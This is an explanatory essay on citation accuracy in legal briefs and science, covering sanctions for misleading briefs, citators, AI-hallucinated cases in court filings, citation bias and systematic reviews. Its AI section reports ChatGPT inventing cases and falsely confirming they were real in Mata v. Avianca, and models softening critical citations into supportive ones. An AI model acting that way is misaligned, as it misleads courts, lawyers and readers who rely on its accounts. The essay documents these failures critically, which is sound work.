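A landlord sued the US Postal Service over electricity bills. In May 2006 the government filed a counterclaim for a 15% surcharge that the landlord had been adding, and the landlord objected that it was too late. The government's lawyer, Michael Kiely, replied that the official in charge of the contract "was not aware of the claim until February of 2006". Kiely was repeating what the official had told him, but he himself had heard about the surcharge in November 2004. The trial judge thought the sentence implied that nobody in the government had known before 2006, and reprimanded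 him.

The Federal Circuit reversed the reprimand. The landlord's motion had included bills from 1996 marked "+15%", and the government had not disputed them, so the judge already knew the facts that Kiely had supposedly hidden. Kiely argued that the claim did not exist until the official approved it, so the important date was when the official found out. The court did not decide whether he was right, but it distinguished making a losing argument from making one that deserves punishment. The trial judge had also relied on Kiely's conduct in an earlier case without warning him, which was a separate ground for reversal.

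Walser had cut a limiting phrase out of a judge's sentence, whereas Kiely had not altered anyone's words. Walser's case is easier to judge because a reader can compare a quotation with its source, while what a true sentence implies depends partly on what the reader already knows.

In *Level 3 Communications v. United States*, according to PubKGroup's *Federal Circuit Reverses Sanctions Order Against DOJ Attorney*, a government lawyer said that "performance" of a disputed telecommunications contract would not begin until 1 December, and that the winning company would only be preparing the circuit until then. The company finished early and began the lease, but the government did not tell the court. The trial judge found that the lawyer's use of "performance" and the government's later silence breached the duty of candour. The Federal Circuit found the silence troubling but reversed, because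 nothing indicated that the lawyer had intended to mislead anyone.

Courts also disagree about how much intent matters when a judge, rather than the opponent, raises the issue. Clevenger noted that some courts require bad faith, while others ask only whether a competent lawyer could reasonably have filed the document. Walser received a reprimand without a finding of bad faith. The same misstatement might go unpunished in another court, so a list of punished lawyers is a poor measure of how many briefs are misleading.

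### Checking whether a case still stands

Even an accurately described holding may no longer be the law. A higher court may have reversed the ruling, changing the result in that case, or a court may have overruled the precedent by rejecting its rule in a later case. Neither changes the text of the old opinion, so a saved copy doesn't show that anything has happened, much like an old download of a paper that has since been retracted.

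Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, an index of how later cases treated an earlier one. The best known are Shepard's, first printed in the nineteenth century and now part of the Lexis database, and KeyCite, on the rival database Westlaw. The publishers go through new opinions and label how each one treated the older cases it cites. The later court may have followed the older case, criticised it, overruled it or "distinguished" it, meaning that it found the facts too different for the rule to apply. A red symbol beside a case warns that it is no longer good law on at least one point, and a yellow one marks milder negative treatment.

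The symbols are only a summary. A case may have decided five points of law and lost its authority on one, so a red flag does not rule out citing it for the other four. A court can also reject a rule without naming every old case that relied on it, which may leave those cases unflagged. The lawyer has to read the later opinion to see which point it rejected.

Citators often miss or mislabel negative treatment. In 2018 the law librarian Paul Hellyer reported that Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments he examined, and that BCite, Bloomberg Law's citator, had done so for more than two thirds. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than many lawyers probably assume. The figures don't mean that a third of overruled cases look sound, because they include treatments that a citator found but mislabelled.

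### An opponent, a judge and a penalty

The opposing lawyer is probably the most valuable check, because a client is paying them to find faults in the brief. By contrast, most of the peer reviewers in Xu and colleagues' survey said they did not check references thoroughly. Some AI researchers have proposed having two systems argue against each other, so that each has a similar reason to find the other's errors. But an opposing lawyer has a motive to expose only the errors that hurt their own client, so neither side gains by correcting a misstatement that suits both.

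Judges are supposed to catch errors that opposing counsel misses. Whipsnade and Loophole were writing when each Federal Circuit judge had three law clerks, and they quote Judge Plager's remark that a cropped quotation "rarely goes unnoticed" because clerks love to point one out. They go further and claim that it "never fools a court". Neither Plager nor his former colleagues could know this, because the opinion of a court fooled by a cropped quotation would not reveal the error. Medical researchers sampled references at random, so they also found errors that nobody had noticed.

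Judges' mistakes can spread because other people trust judges. In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, published a notice reminding lawyers to check their filings. According to National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026), the notice cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B), which concerns forms in bankruptcy appeals, apparently instead of Rule 46(b)(1)(B), which concerns disciplining lawyers. A large law firm and another judge repeated the wrong number, and it was still on the court's website more than two years later.

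Penalties give lawyers a reason to check before filing, but even a reprimand can damage a career, so judges also have a reason for restraint. Whipsnade and Loophole warn that judges can mistake sloppy work for deceit, and the Federal Circuit took Kiely's reputation into account when it closely reviewed his reprimand.

### Invented cases in AI drafts

In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases to support a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. *AI Hallucination Cases*, the researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated errors, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of real cases in that case, *Mata v. Avianca*. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, Schwartz and a colleague at first stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions,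 which ChatGPT had also written.

Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found bad faith, partly because they had defended the cases after the first challenge. I, Cringely's *The Cases That Don’t Exist* (2026) adds that Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and it had said yes. A copy of a source is useful evidence only if it comes from somewhere other than the system that cited it.

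*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. Most of the people responsible in the United States were not lawyers. In October, Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Some entries record only a warning.

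The true number is certainly higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many invented citations escape notice, that courts don't mention all the ones they find, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. The count also can't be converted to a rate, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI and checked properly.

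The number of new cases appears to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, but it may shrink as he finds more decisions. The database had 2,184 cases on 10 October, and he had added another 150 by late November. Only 117 cases dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of those he added were from earlier quarters.

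His explanation is also uncertain. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall steadily, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best model from mid-2024. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, and lawyers may be using products that search before answering. Publicity and fines may also have made people more careful, or the remaining errors may be harder to see. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports the fall along with a warning from the scholar who measured it that the risks now extend beyond invented material.

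Two published breakdowns show what kinds of errors courts have found. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives a company's analysis of 3,609 individual errors. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) gives approximate case counts from Charlotin's database, which held about 1,800 cases at the time. One case can appear in several rows.

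| | Share of errors (Legal Reader) | Number of cases (Blaze News) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 53% | about 1,500 |
| Real case misrepresented | 26% | about 750 |
| False quotation | 20% | about 500 |

The split probably exaggerates the share of invented cases, because anyone with a legal database can discover one in a minute, while finding a misrepresented case requires reading it. Blaze News also counted a little over 30 cases with outdated advice and 15 with repealed laws. Those counts are low either because AI systems seldom rely on old law or because few people notice when they do.

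### When the cited case is real

Companies that sell legal research tools have tried to solve the problem by making the tools retrieve real documents before answering. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested several of these tools in 2024 with more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. The error rates were 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. In one example, a tool answered a question about abortion law with the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case and once supported the answer, so checking only that the case existed would not have caught the error.

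Developers have changed these tools since then, and the rates may be lower now, but users still encounter this kind of error. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answer might be that courts were split, with a citation to a case that supposedly allowed the defence under certain conditions, but "when you read the case", that was not in it.

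Some lawyers have used AI to check AI-generated work. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. After he filed more false citations despite warnings, the judge entered judgment against his client and later ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported him. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that in Louisiana, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards found seven quotations that were missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them.

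Opponents and judges caught errors in these cases, but neither check is reliable. According to I, Cringely, a retired Air Force colonel representing himself exposed the false quotations and misstated holdings in one Justice Department brief. In Mississippi, the errors came from the judge's own office, where a law clerk had used an AI tool to draft an order that cited a nonexistent decision and included invented passages of legislation. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit moved the case to another judge in October 2026.

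Deleting a false citation doesn't repair the argument that relied on it. In Oregon, lawyers took invented cases out of a brief but left the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. Vaquill reports that the court called this a coverup, and the penalties and costs eventually came to about $110,000. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations and kept the false claims as his own words. A program that looks for exact quotations would have flagged the first version but not the second.

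Programs that read the cited cases might catch more of these errors, but they also raise many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from briefs and tested five models. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search for cases, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines this recall (R) with precision (P), was only 55.0%:

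F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If both figures cover the same set of flags, precision was about 41%, so about six in ten flags were false alarms. All five models had trouble with the subtler kinds of error. They also could not open every source, because many cases are in subscription databases. People without a lawyer often have the same problem, and may be able to confirm that a case exists but not read what the court held.

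## Measuring which studies get cited and which are ignored

Readers of a scientific article usually have no one to tell them which studies it omits, whereas in court the opposing lawyer can point out a case that a brief left out.

*Don't Let the Truth Get in the Way of a Good Story* (Kivimäki, Batty and colleagues, 2014) looked at seven studies of stress at work and heart disease. The most cited one, which Kivimäki himself had led, found that people under strain at work had 2.2 times the risk of other people. A meta-analysis, which combined the results of 26 studies, put the figure at 1.34. An author who cited only Kivimäki's study could describe it accurately and still make the extra risk look more than three times as large as the combined evidence suggests.

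Citation bias occurs when authors cite studies more or less often because of the studies' results. Publication bias happens earlier, when results never reach a journal or appear there in a more flattering form. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* describes this for antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Journals published 37 of 38 positive trials as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials as negative, and they published another five negative trials with the results reframed as positive. An author who fairly cited everything in print would still have missed most of the negative evidence, and citation bias can further distort the evidence that was published.

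### How researchers measure citation bias

Researchers collect every published study they can find on one question. They search databases instead of following reference lists, so they also find uncited studies. They then sort the studies into two groups by result and compare how often other authors cite each group.

In *Citation bias*, Gøtzsche describes his 1987 study of arthritis drugs, probably the first to measure the bias in medical trials. For each article, he compared the share of positive trials in its reference list with the share among all the trials its authors could have cited. The references favoured the new drug in 44 articles, disfavoured it in 22 and were neutral in ten.

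Later researchers counted possible citations. If one article appeared before the authors of another submitted theirs, the second could have cited the first. In research on bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in some plastics, authors made 8% of the possible citations to studies with statistically significant results, meaning results that chance alone would rarely produce. They made 5% of the possible citations to studies with non-significant results. Researchers often compare two such percentages, p₁ and p₂, with an odds ratio:

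OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here the odds ratio is about 1.65, close to the simple ratio of 1.6. The two differ more when citations are common. If authors made 60% of the possible citations to one group and 40% of those to the other, the simple ratio would be 1.5 but the odds ratio would be 2.25.

Positive studies may also be larger or better designed, so researchers use statistical models to compare studies that are similar in those respects. Adjusting for the journal is more controversial. Suppose every article in a prominent journal receives 40 citations and every article in a minor one receives 10. The prominent journal publishes eight of ten positive trials and two of ten negative ones, and the minor journal publishes the rest. Positive trials then average 34 citations and negative trials 16. Adjusting for the journal removes this difference, although anyone following citations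 would still come across the positive trials about twice as often.

Gøtzsche describes a similar result from a 2013 study of 458 articles. Significant studies received twice as many citations as the others, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other articles cite its papers. This suggests that authors did not favour significant studies among articles in journals with similar impact factors, though it does not show that the literature gave readers a balanced picture.

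### How large the bias is

*Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 52 studies of citation bias. Its estimates depend on what counts as a positive study.

| Meaning of "positive" | Citations compared with other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The result was statistically significant | 1.6 times | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| The result supported the researchers' hypothesis | 1.8 times | 1.4 to 2.4 |
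| The result was in the positive direction | 2.1 times | 1.3 to 3.6 |
| The authors explicitly concluded that they had found support | 2.7 times | 2.0 to 3.7 |

Of the 52 studies, 29 found citation bias, 12 had mixed results and 11 found none. The evidence was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences. The bias can also favor unsupportive studies. Gøtzsche cites an analysis of pneumococcal vaccine reviews in which unsupportive trials were twice as likely to be cited as supportive ones. Most of the unsupportive trials were newer, so the reviewers may simply have preferred recent work.

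Gøtzsche found that the review had missed his 1987 study and another from his group, although both had "reference bias" in their titles and three of the studies in the review had cited the 1987 one. The European Chemical Industry Council paid for the review through a research programme. The programme had no role in the review's design, but chemical companies may benefit from doubts about how scientists cite evidence of harm.

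### Eight stroke trials

*Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* (Misemer, Platts-Mills and Jones, 2016) compared trials of tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots. The trials came from a 2014 systematic review, excluding small pilot studies. "Positive" trials found a significant benefit on their main measure, and "neutral" trials found no significant difference. The two "negative" trials were stopped early because of safety concerns.

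| Result | Trials | Patients | Citations per trial per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | 1,445 | 333 |
| Neutral | 4 | 4,556 | 96 |
| Negative | 2 | 755 | 35 |

The two positive trials had 21% of the patients but received 60% of the citations. Size and quality don't explain the difference. Two of the trials appeared in leading medical journals in 1995, with 624 and 620 patients and the same quality score, yet the positive one received 330 citations a year and the neutral one 106.

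A positive trial that treated patients 3 to 4.5 hours after a stroke received over six times as many citations a year as a negative trial with a window of 3 to 5 hours. Some trials treated patients sooner than others, which could be a good reason to cite them for particular purposes, but these two windows are so similar that timing probably doesn't explain the gap.

Misemer and colleagues did not examine what authors said about the trials they cited. An author explaining why hospitals use tPA needs to cite a trial that found a benefit, and may do so without hiding anything. The nearly tenfold difference in citations between positive and negative trials is therefore good evidence that the trials received unequal attention, but weaker evidence that authors treated the negative ones unfairly.

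### Bisphenol A and swimming pools

Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019), in *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A*, found 169 articles with 12,432 possible citations between them, of which authors had made 808. After adjustment for study design, statistically significant studies had 1.48 times the odds of being cited, and articles whose authors concluded that BPA was harmful had 1.65 times the odds.

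Authorship mattered more. The odds of citation were 5.2 times as high if the citing and cited articles shared an author, and 3.3 times as high if the cited article had an author whose work was already among the most cited in the network. Sixty articles received no citations from the others, though the newest had had little time to receive any.

Authors were not clearly more likely to cite articles whose results matched their own, and authors on both sides seem to have cited the studies that reported harm. The preference for positive studies therefore probably did not come mainly from authors looking for support, though it may have in the myositis literature.

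*Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017), by the same team, examines the claim that swimming in chlorinated pools can cause asthma in children. The team classed each article twice, by its authors' conclusion and by its data. Articles whose authors supported the claim had 1.8 times the odds of being cited (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.9). Whether the data supported the claim had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.4, 95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.3).

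This could mean that authors cite what an abstract claims without looking at the results, but the evidence is weak. The analysis covered only 36 articles, and the two confidence intervals overlap heavily. Before the researchers adjusted for article type, both odds ratios were 1.4. When they excluded reviews, commentaries and two unusual studies, the data and the authors' conclusions both predicted citation. They describe the finding as "not robust".

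The researchers also found that authors had interpreted 40% of the negative results as positive, and none of the positive results as negative. Some of these disagreements may be reasonable, because the researchers gave a doctor's diagnosis priority over lung and blood tests. But someone who read only the authors' conclusions would get a more alarming impression than someone who read the results.

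### How few earlier trials new trials cite

Authors can leave out most of the evidence without favouring either side. In *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (2011), Robinson and Goodman used 227 meta-analyses to match 1,523 trials with earlier trials of the same treatments. Half of the trial reports cited 21% or less of the earlier trials. Of the 1,101 reports that could have cited at least five earlier trials, 23% cited none and another 23% cited only one.

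The median number of earlier trials cited was two, and it did not rise when there were more to cite. When authors cite so few trials, even a moderate preference for positive ones can have a large effect. Suppose an author cites two trials from a pool of five positive and five negative ones. If the author chooses at random, both will be positive 22% of the time. If the author is twice as likely to pick any given positive trial as any given negative one, this rises to 41%.

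The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) suggested that meta-analyses may include trials that researchers running a new trial would not consider relevant. Robinson and Goodman could not find out why researchers left earlier trials uncited, and acknowledged that the researchers might have considered those trials when planning their own. Science News' *Citation amnesia* reports that when the two presented their early results at a conference, one scientist said he had cut references to meet a journal's page limit.

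Page limits don't fully explain why reports leave out earlier trials. Of the 15 reports that cited the smallest share of earlier trials, four wrongly claimed to be the first on their subject. Gøtzsche describes research on aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery, in which only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, although it was 28 times the median size.

### Do positive studies deserve more citations?

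Authors have good reasons to prefer some studies. In both the BPA and the swimming literature, larger studies received more citations. The researchers who analysed the swimming literature also found that authors favoured articles with data over opinion pieces and reviews, and favoured articles specifically about swimming and asthma.

Quality is a less convincing explanation. According to Gøtzsche, the 2017 review found no relation between a study's quality and its citations. In Kivimäki and colleagues' comparison, the most cited study had the lowest quality score, 4 out of 12, and the two least cited studies scored 8. One of the seven studies had no score, so the comparison is only an illustration. In the BPA literature, adjusting for study design barely changed the preference for citing positive results. But design is a crude measure of quality and relevance, and a better one might explain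 more of that preference.

Some of the inequality may come from habit. Robinson told the conference that once one report had cited a trial, the odds of another citation doubled. Later authors may have copied the reference or found the trial because someone had cited it. A study that is cited early can therefore keep getting more citations than others without anyone judging it to be better.

### What language models choose to cite

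A language model learns from a literature that mentions famous studies repeatedly. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) found that models favoured highly cited papers even more than people did. A larger follow-up, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), gave models a paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked them for a set number of relevant references.

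Unlike those experiments, *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would dispute the work it cited. It removed sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers presented at three language-technology conferences in 2025. Six models received the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences immediately before and after each gap, and had to write a replacement sentence citing the same number of real works. Another model then labelled the original and replacement sentences as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it, or merely mentioning it.

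People wrote contrasting citations 19% of the time, compared with 11% to 17% for the models. When the original sentence was contrasting, the models wrote a supporting one in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases. They made the opposite change in 3.6% to 7.6%. One paper cited evidence that language models fail at a practical form of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think. With that sentence removed, GPT-5.1 wrote that models can show such abilities and cited a different paper.

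In that example, the model guessed what belonged in the gap without seeing the original sentence, so it had not misreported a source. A lack of context might explain some wrong guesses, but guessing alone should not favour support so strongly, because people wrote supporting and contrasting citations about equally often. Giving GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph and the abstract did not bring it closer to the human pattern, and neither did live web search.

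The models also chose more highly cited papers than people did. The difference was greatest for supporting citations, where the models' choices had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers could compare only references they found in a database (40% to 82% of each model's output), and a model is probably more likely to recall a famous paper's title correctly.

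People cited their own work or a direct co-author's 7% to 10% of the time, while no model chose such papers more than 1.6% of the time. This difference is substantial, because shared authorship was one of the strongest predictors of citation in the BPA and swimming literatures. Models may therefore point authors to papers from outside their own circle. The comparison covers only the minority of citations for which the researchers could trace a connection between the authors.

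All the papers came from one field, and the developers have since released newer models than the six in the experiment. The labels are also uncertain. The paper lists the lack of validation against human judgement as a limitation, but an appendix reports that three people labelled 90 of the original sentences and that the main model judge matched their majority 73% of the time. The same people labelled GPT-5.1's versions of 77 of the sentences, and by their majority vote, contrasting citations fell from 26% to 18%. The model judge's labels showed a fall from 35% to 19% on the same sentences, so they may overstate the loss of criticism.

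"Contrasting" is also a broad category that includes both evidence against a paper's claims and rival methods the paper claims to improve on. Liu and colleagues did not classify the cited studies by their results, so their experiment can't establish whether models prefer positive findings.

A preference for popular papers could produce that bias indirectly. A model that chose among the eight stroke trials by citation count would pick the two positive ones even if it ignored their results. Citation counts are also a poor guide to accuracy. *Meta-assessment of bias in science* (2017) warns that highly cited studies, like small and early ones, may report inflated results.

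## Systematic review as a remedy for selective citation

Researchers could measure the neglect of the unfavourable stroke trials because a systematic review had already listed the trials. In a systematic review, researchers fix the question, the search and the rules for including studies before they begin, and then account for every study they find. They still have opinions, but they leave a record that others can check for bias. Medicine has developed the method furthest, largely through Cochrane, an international organisation founded in 1993 that reviews the effects of health care.

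### Two readings of the vitamin C trials

In the 1970s, the chemist and Nobel laureate Linus Pauling argued that large doses of vitamin C prevent colds and make them milder. He explained in *Ascorbic Acid and the Common Cold* that the public believed this but medical authorities did not, so he examined the controlled trials himself. Hemilä (2012), in *Meta-analyses on vitamin C and the common cold*, describes two analyses that Pauling published in 1971, one combining four placebo-controlled trials and the other using the best two.

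Pauling combined the trials' P values by Fisher's method. A P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment does nothing. For k trials, the method calculates

X² = −2 (ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln Pₖ)

and compares the total with what chance would produce. Pauling obtained P = 0.0014 for the number of colds and P = 0.000022 for the total burden of illness. But a combined P value gives no size for the effect, and one striking trial can produce it. If three trials have P values of 0.5 and a fourth has 0.0005, X² is 19.4 and the combined P value is about 0.013, although three of the four trials found next to nothing. For the size of the benefit, Pauling relied on a single trial of schoolchildren at a skiing camp in the Swiss Alps, according to Hemilä's *Vitamin C supplementation and the common cold* (1997).

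Kleijnen, ter Riet and Knipschild (1989) looked for every trial comparing vitamin C alone with a control group. They searched a printed index of medical articles, followed up the references in everything they found, and repeated the search by computer, which added nothing. They found 61 trials, some in dissertations or in German, Swedish and Spanish journals. They scored each trial out of 12 for its methods and described in detail the 11 that scored at least eight. Only one of the 11 found fewer colds among people taking vitamin C, and that effect was small. Seven found that colds were about 10% shorter or milder, and four found no such effect.

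Pauling could not have cited many of the 61 trials in 1971 because they took place later. But about half of the publications in Kleijnen's list date from before 1970, and Pauling's larger analysis used only four trials. Leaving some out was defensible, because he wanted placebo-controlled trials with more than a token dose. Kleijnen gave no trial from before 1970 a high quality score, so Pauling would have had no trials to combine under the same quality rule.

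Knipschild later used Pauling's popular book *How to Live Longer and Feel Better* (1986) as an example of selective quotation. Greenhalgh (1997) repeated the comparison for doctors in *How to read a paper*. She wrote that one or two trials strongly suggested that vitamin C could prevent colds, while far more "did not show any beneficial effect". Her summary is fair on prevention, but it too is slightly selective, because it leaves out the seven good trials in which colds were shorter or milder.

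### The steps and the distortions they block

Three documents set most of the current rules for systematic reviews. The *Cochrane Handbook* explains how to do a review, PRISMA 2020 is a 27-item checklist of what to report, and GRADE is a system for rating confidence in the results.

Reviewers begin by writing a protocol with an exact question, and many register it in PROSPERO, a public database. Greenhalgh's example starts with "Do anticoagulants prevent strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation?" and narrows it to warfarin-type drugs, compared with placebo, in patients who have already had a stroke. If the reviewers change the question after seeing which answer looks better, a reader can spot the change by comparing the protocol with the finished review.

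Systematic reviewers search several databases and, under PRISMA, publish the full search for each so that others can repeat it. This prevents them from relying on the papers they already know and exposes gaps in the search. *The lethal consequences of failing to make full use of all relevant evidence* (Iain Chalmers, 2007) describes the death of Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer who inhaled the drug hexamethonium in an experiment at Johns Hopkins. The researchers had relied on the database Medline, which gave them nothing published before 1966, so they missed earlier evidence of the drug's dangers in other sources.

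Reviewers also need to set their inclusion rules before they see the results. Greenhalgh describes a 1994 spoof in which Carl Counsell and colleagues rolled red, white and green dice to stand for three stroke treatments. Together, the dice "trials" showed no significant benefit. The researchers then left out several negative trials as if they had never been published, dropped the red dice because they looked harmful, and excluded other trials for poor quality. Dice therapy now appeared to work, with a highly significant result. Real reviewers make the same exclusions, often for good reasons, so a reader can't tell from an exclusion alone whether the result prompted it.

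The *Cochrane Handbook* calls for at least two people to decide independently whether each study meets the review's inclusion criteria. This catches oversights and makes it harder for one person's preferences to determine which studies are included. In a randomised experiment, Gartlehner and colleagues (2020) found that a single person screening abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies, while pairs missed 3%. If two people's mistakes were unrelated, pairs would miss only about 1.7% (0.13 × 0.13) rather than 3%, so some studies are probably hard for everyone to recognise.

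PRISMA asks reviewers to publish a diagram showing how many records they found and removed at each stage. It also asks them to cite studies that seemed to qualify but did not, and to explain why. Without that list, a reader cannot tell a study the reviewers rejected from one they never found. Kleijnen listed all the trials and named those that scored seven, one point too low for detailed discussion, so a reader who thinks the threshold was too strict can look at them.

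Reviewers next rate the risk of bias in each study, so that they judge favourable and unfavourable trials by the same standard. Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials has separate ratings for problems such as missing data and flaws in how researchers assigned patients to groups. Separate ratings can reveal weaknesses that a single total, such as Kleijnen's score out of 12, hides. One of the two highest scores, 10, went to a trial of 862 marine recruits, although the researchers had left 188 of the men out of the analysis, including 123 who stopped taking their pills.

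If the studies are similar enough, reviewers combine the results in a meta-analysis. The usual method gives each result yᵢ a weight that depends on its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty:

Pooled effect = Σ(yᵢ / SEᵢ²) / Σ(1 / SEᵢ²)

Suppose a small trial finds that a treatment shortens colds by 1 day, with a standard error of 0.5, and a large one finds that it shortens them by 0.1 days, with a standard error of 0.1. The plain average is 0.55 days, but the weighted average is 0.13, because the large trial gets 25 times the weight. Weighting stops a reviewer from basing the conclusion on one dramatic result. Pooling trials can also reveal effects too small for most single trials to establish. Iain Chalmers cites 17 trials of beta-blockers after a heart attack, only two of which had statistically significant results. Together, all 17 trials, with 20,138 patients, gave clear evidence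 that the drugs save lives. He adds that pooling reduces the effect of chance but does nothing about bias.

The last step is to state how much confidence the evidence deserves. Under GRADE, a body of randomised trials starts at "high" and can fall to "moderate", "low" or "very low" if the trials are biased, inconsistent, imprecise or only indirectly relevant, or if unfavourable ones have probably gone unpublished. *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold* (2013), from the Finnish guideline service Käypä hoito, uses letters for a similar purpose and rates the vitamin C evidence B, marking it down for unexplained variation. Regular users had shorter colds, but trials that started treatment after a cold began did not show the same benefit, a difference that the claim "vitamin C shortens colds" leaves out.

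### What the experts missed about heart attacks

In 1992 Elliott Antman, Thomas Chalmers and colleagues tested how well traditional expert reviews had kept up with trials of heart attack treatments. They used cumulative meta-analysis, which repeats the pooled calculation each time a new trial appears, to find when the evidence for a treatment became convincing. They then compared that date with the advice in textbooks and review articles over 30 years.

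The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, co-written by Iain Chalmers, reports that clot-dissolving drugs were not recommended by more than half of the experts until 13 years after a meta-analysis could have shown that they worked. For antiplatelet drugs, which make clots less likely to form, the delay was 10 years. Seven years after the trials had established that clot-dissolving drugs reduced deaths by about 20%, 14 reviews still left them out or called them experimental. Some experts also kept recommending treatments that did not help or could do harm.

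The comparison benefits from hindsight. Nobody in the 1970s was recalculating the totals after each trial, and repeated recalculation gives chance more opportunities to produce a significant result. Caution has also sometimes been right. Greenhalgh describes a meta-analysis which found that intravenous magnesium helped heart attack patients, but a later trial with 58,000 patients found no benefit. Still, the delays that Antman's team found are too long to attribute to caution, especially where reviews did not mention the treatment.

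Experts can also choose evidence to fit their views. *Of mites and men* (2005) examined narrative reviews about reducing exposure to house dust mites. Narrative reviews have no fixed method, and these reviewers mostly cited trials that supported their opinions. Some used the negative trials they did cite to argue that patients needed stricter measures against mites.

### What a systematic review can't repair

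A careful search still misses trials that nobody published. Iain Chalmers describes a 1980 trial of lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, in which nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. The researchers thought the difference was due to chance, and the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons. The results appeared only in 1993, after similar drugs had killed many thousands of people.

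Kicinski (2013), in *Publication Bias in Recent Meta-Analyses*, looked for signs of missing results in 49 large meta-analyses from four leading medical journals. For each, he estimated how much more likely a significant favourable result was to be included than any other result. He found strong evidence of a preference for favourable results in 10 of the 28 meta-analyses of clinical trials. He inferred missing studies from the pattern of those included, so he couldn't identify particular missing trials. But his findings suggest that a pooled figure in a leading journal may be too favourable even if the reviewers did everything properly.

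Reviewers also choose the question and the rules for including studies. In *Vitamin C for Preventing and Treating the Common Cold*, Douglas and Hemilä (2005) screened literature up to 2004 and included 55 studies, fewer than Kleijnen had found 15 years earlier. They accepted only placebo-controlled trials of at least 200 milligrams a day. That rule is reasonable, but it gives a different set of evidence.

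Different choices have led reviewers to different answers about vitamin C. Thomas Chalmers analysed the trials in 1975. The most recent analysis in the table is a Cochrane review by Hemilä and Chalker (2013), also called *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold*.

| Analysis | Evidence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauling, 1971 | 4 trials | Combined P values | Fewer colds and less illness |
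| Thomas Chalmers, 1975 | 8 trials | Unweighted average | No significant benefit |
| Kleijnen, 1989 | 11 trials, selected from 61 for quality | Count of trials with an effect | No prevention, but colds perhaps 10% shorter and milder |
| Hemilä, 1994 | 21 trials of at least 1 gram a day | Count of trials favouring vitamin C | All 21 favoured it on duration or severity |
| Hemilä and Chalker, 2013 | 29 comparisons for prevention, 31 for duration | Pooled results | No prevention in the general population, but modestly shorter colds |

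Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. Kleijnen recorded an effect only if it was around 10% or more, while Hemilä counted any advantage. Thomas Chalmers gave small and large trials equal weight, and Hemilä (2025) says in *Flawed vitamin C and Common Cold papers* that Chalmers also made mistakes in copying and calculating the data. Hemilä has defended vitamin C for decades, so his criticism of other reviewers deserves the same scrutiny as their criticism of Pauling.

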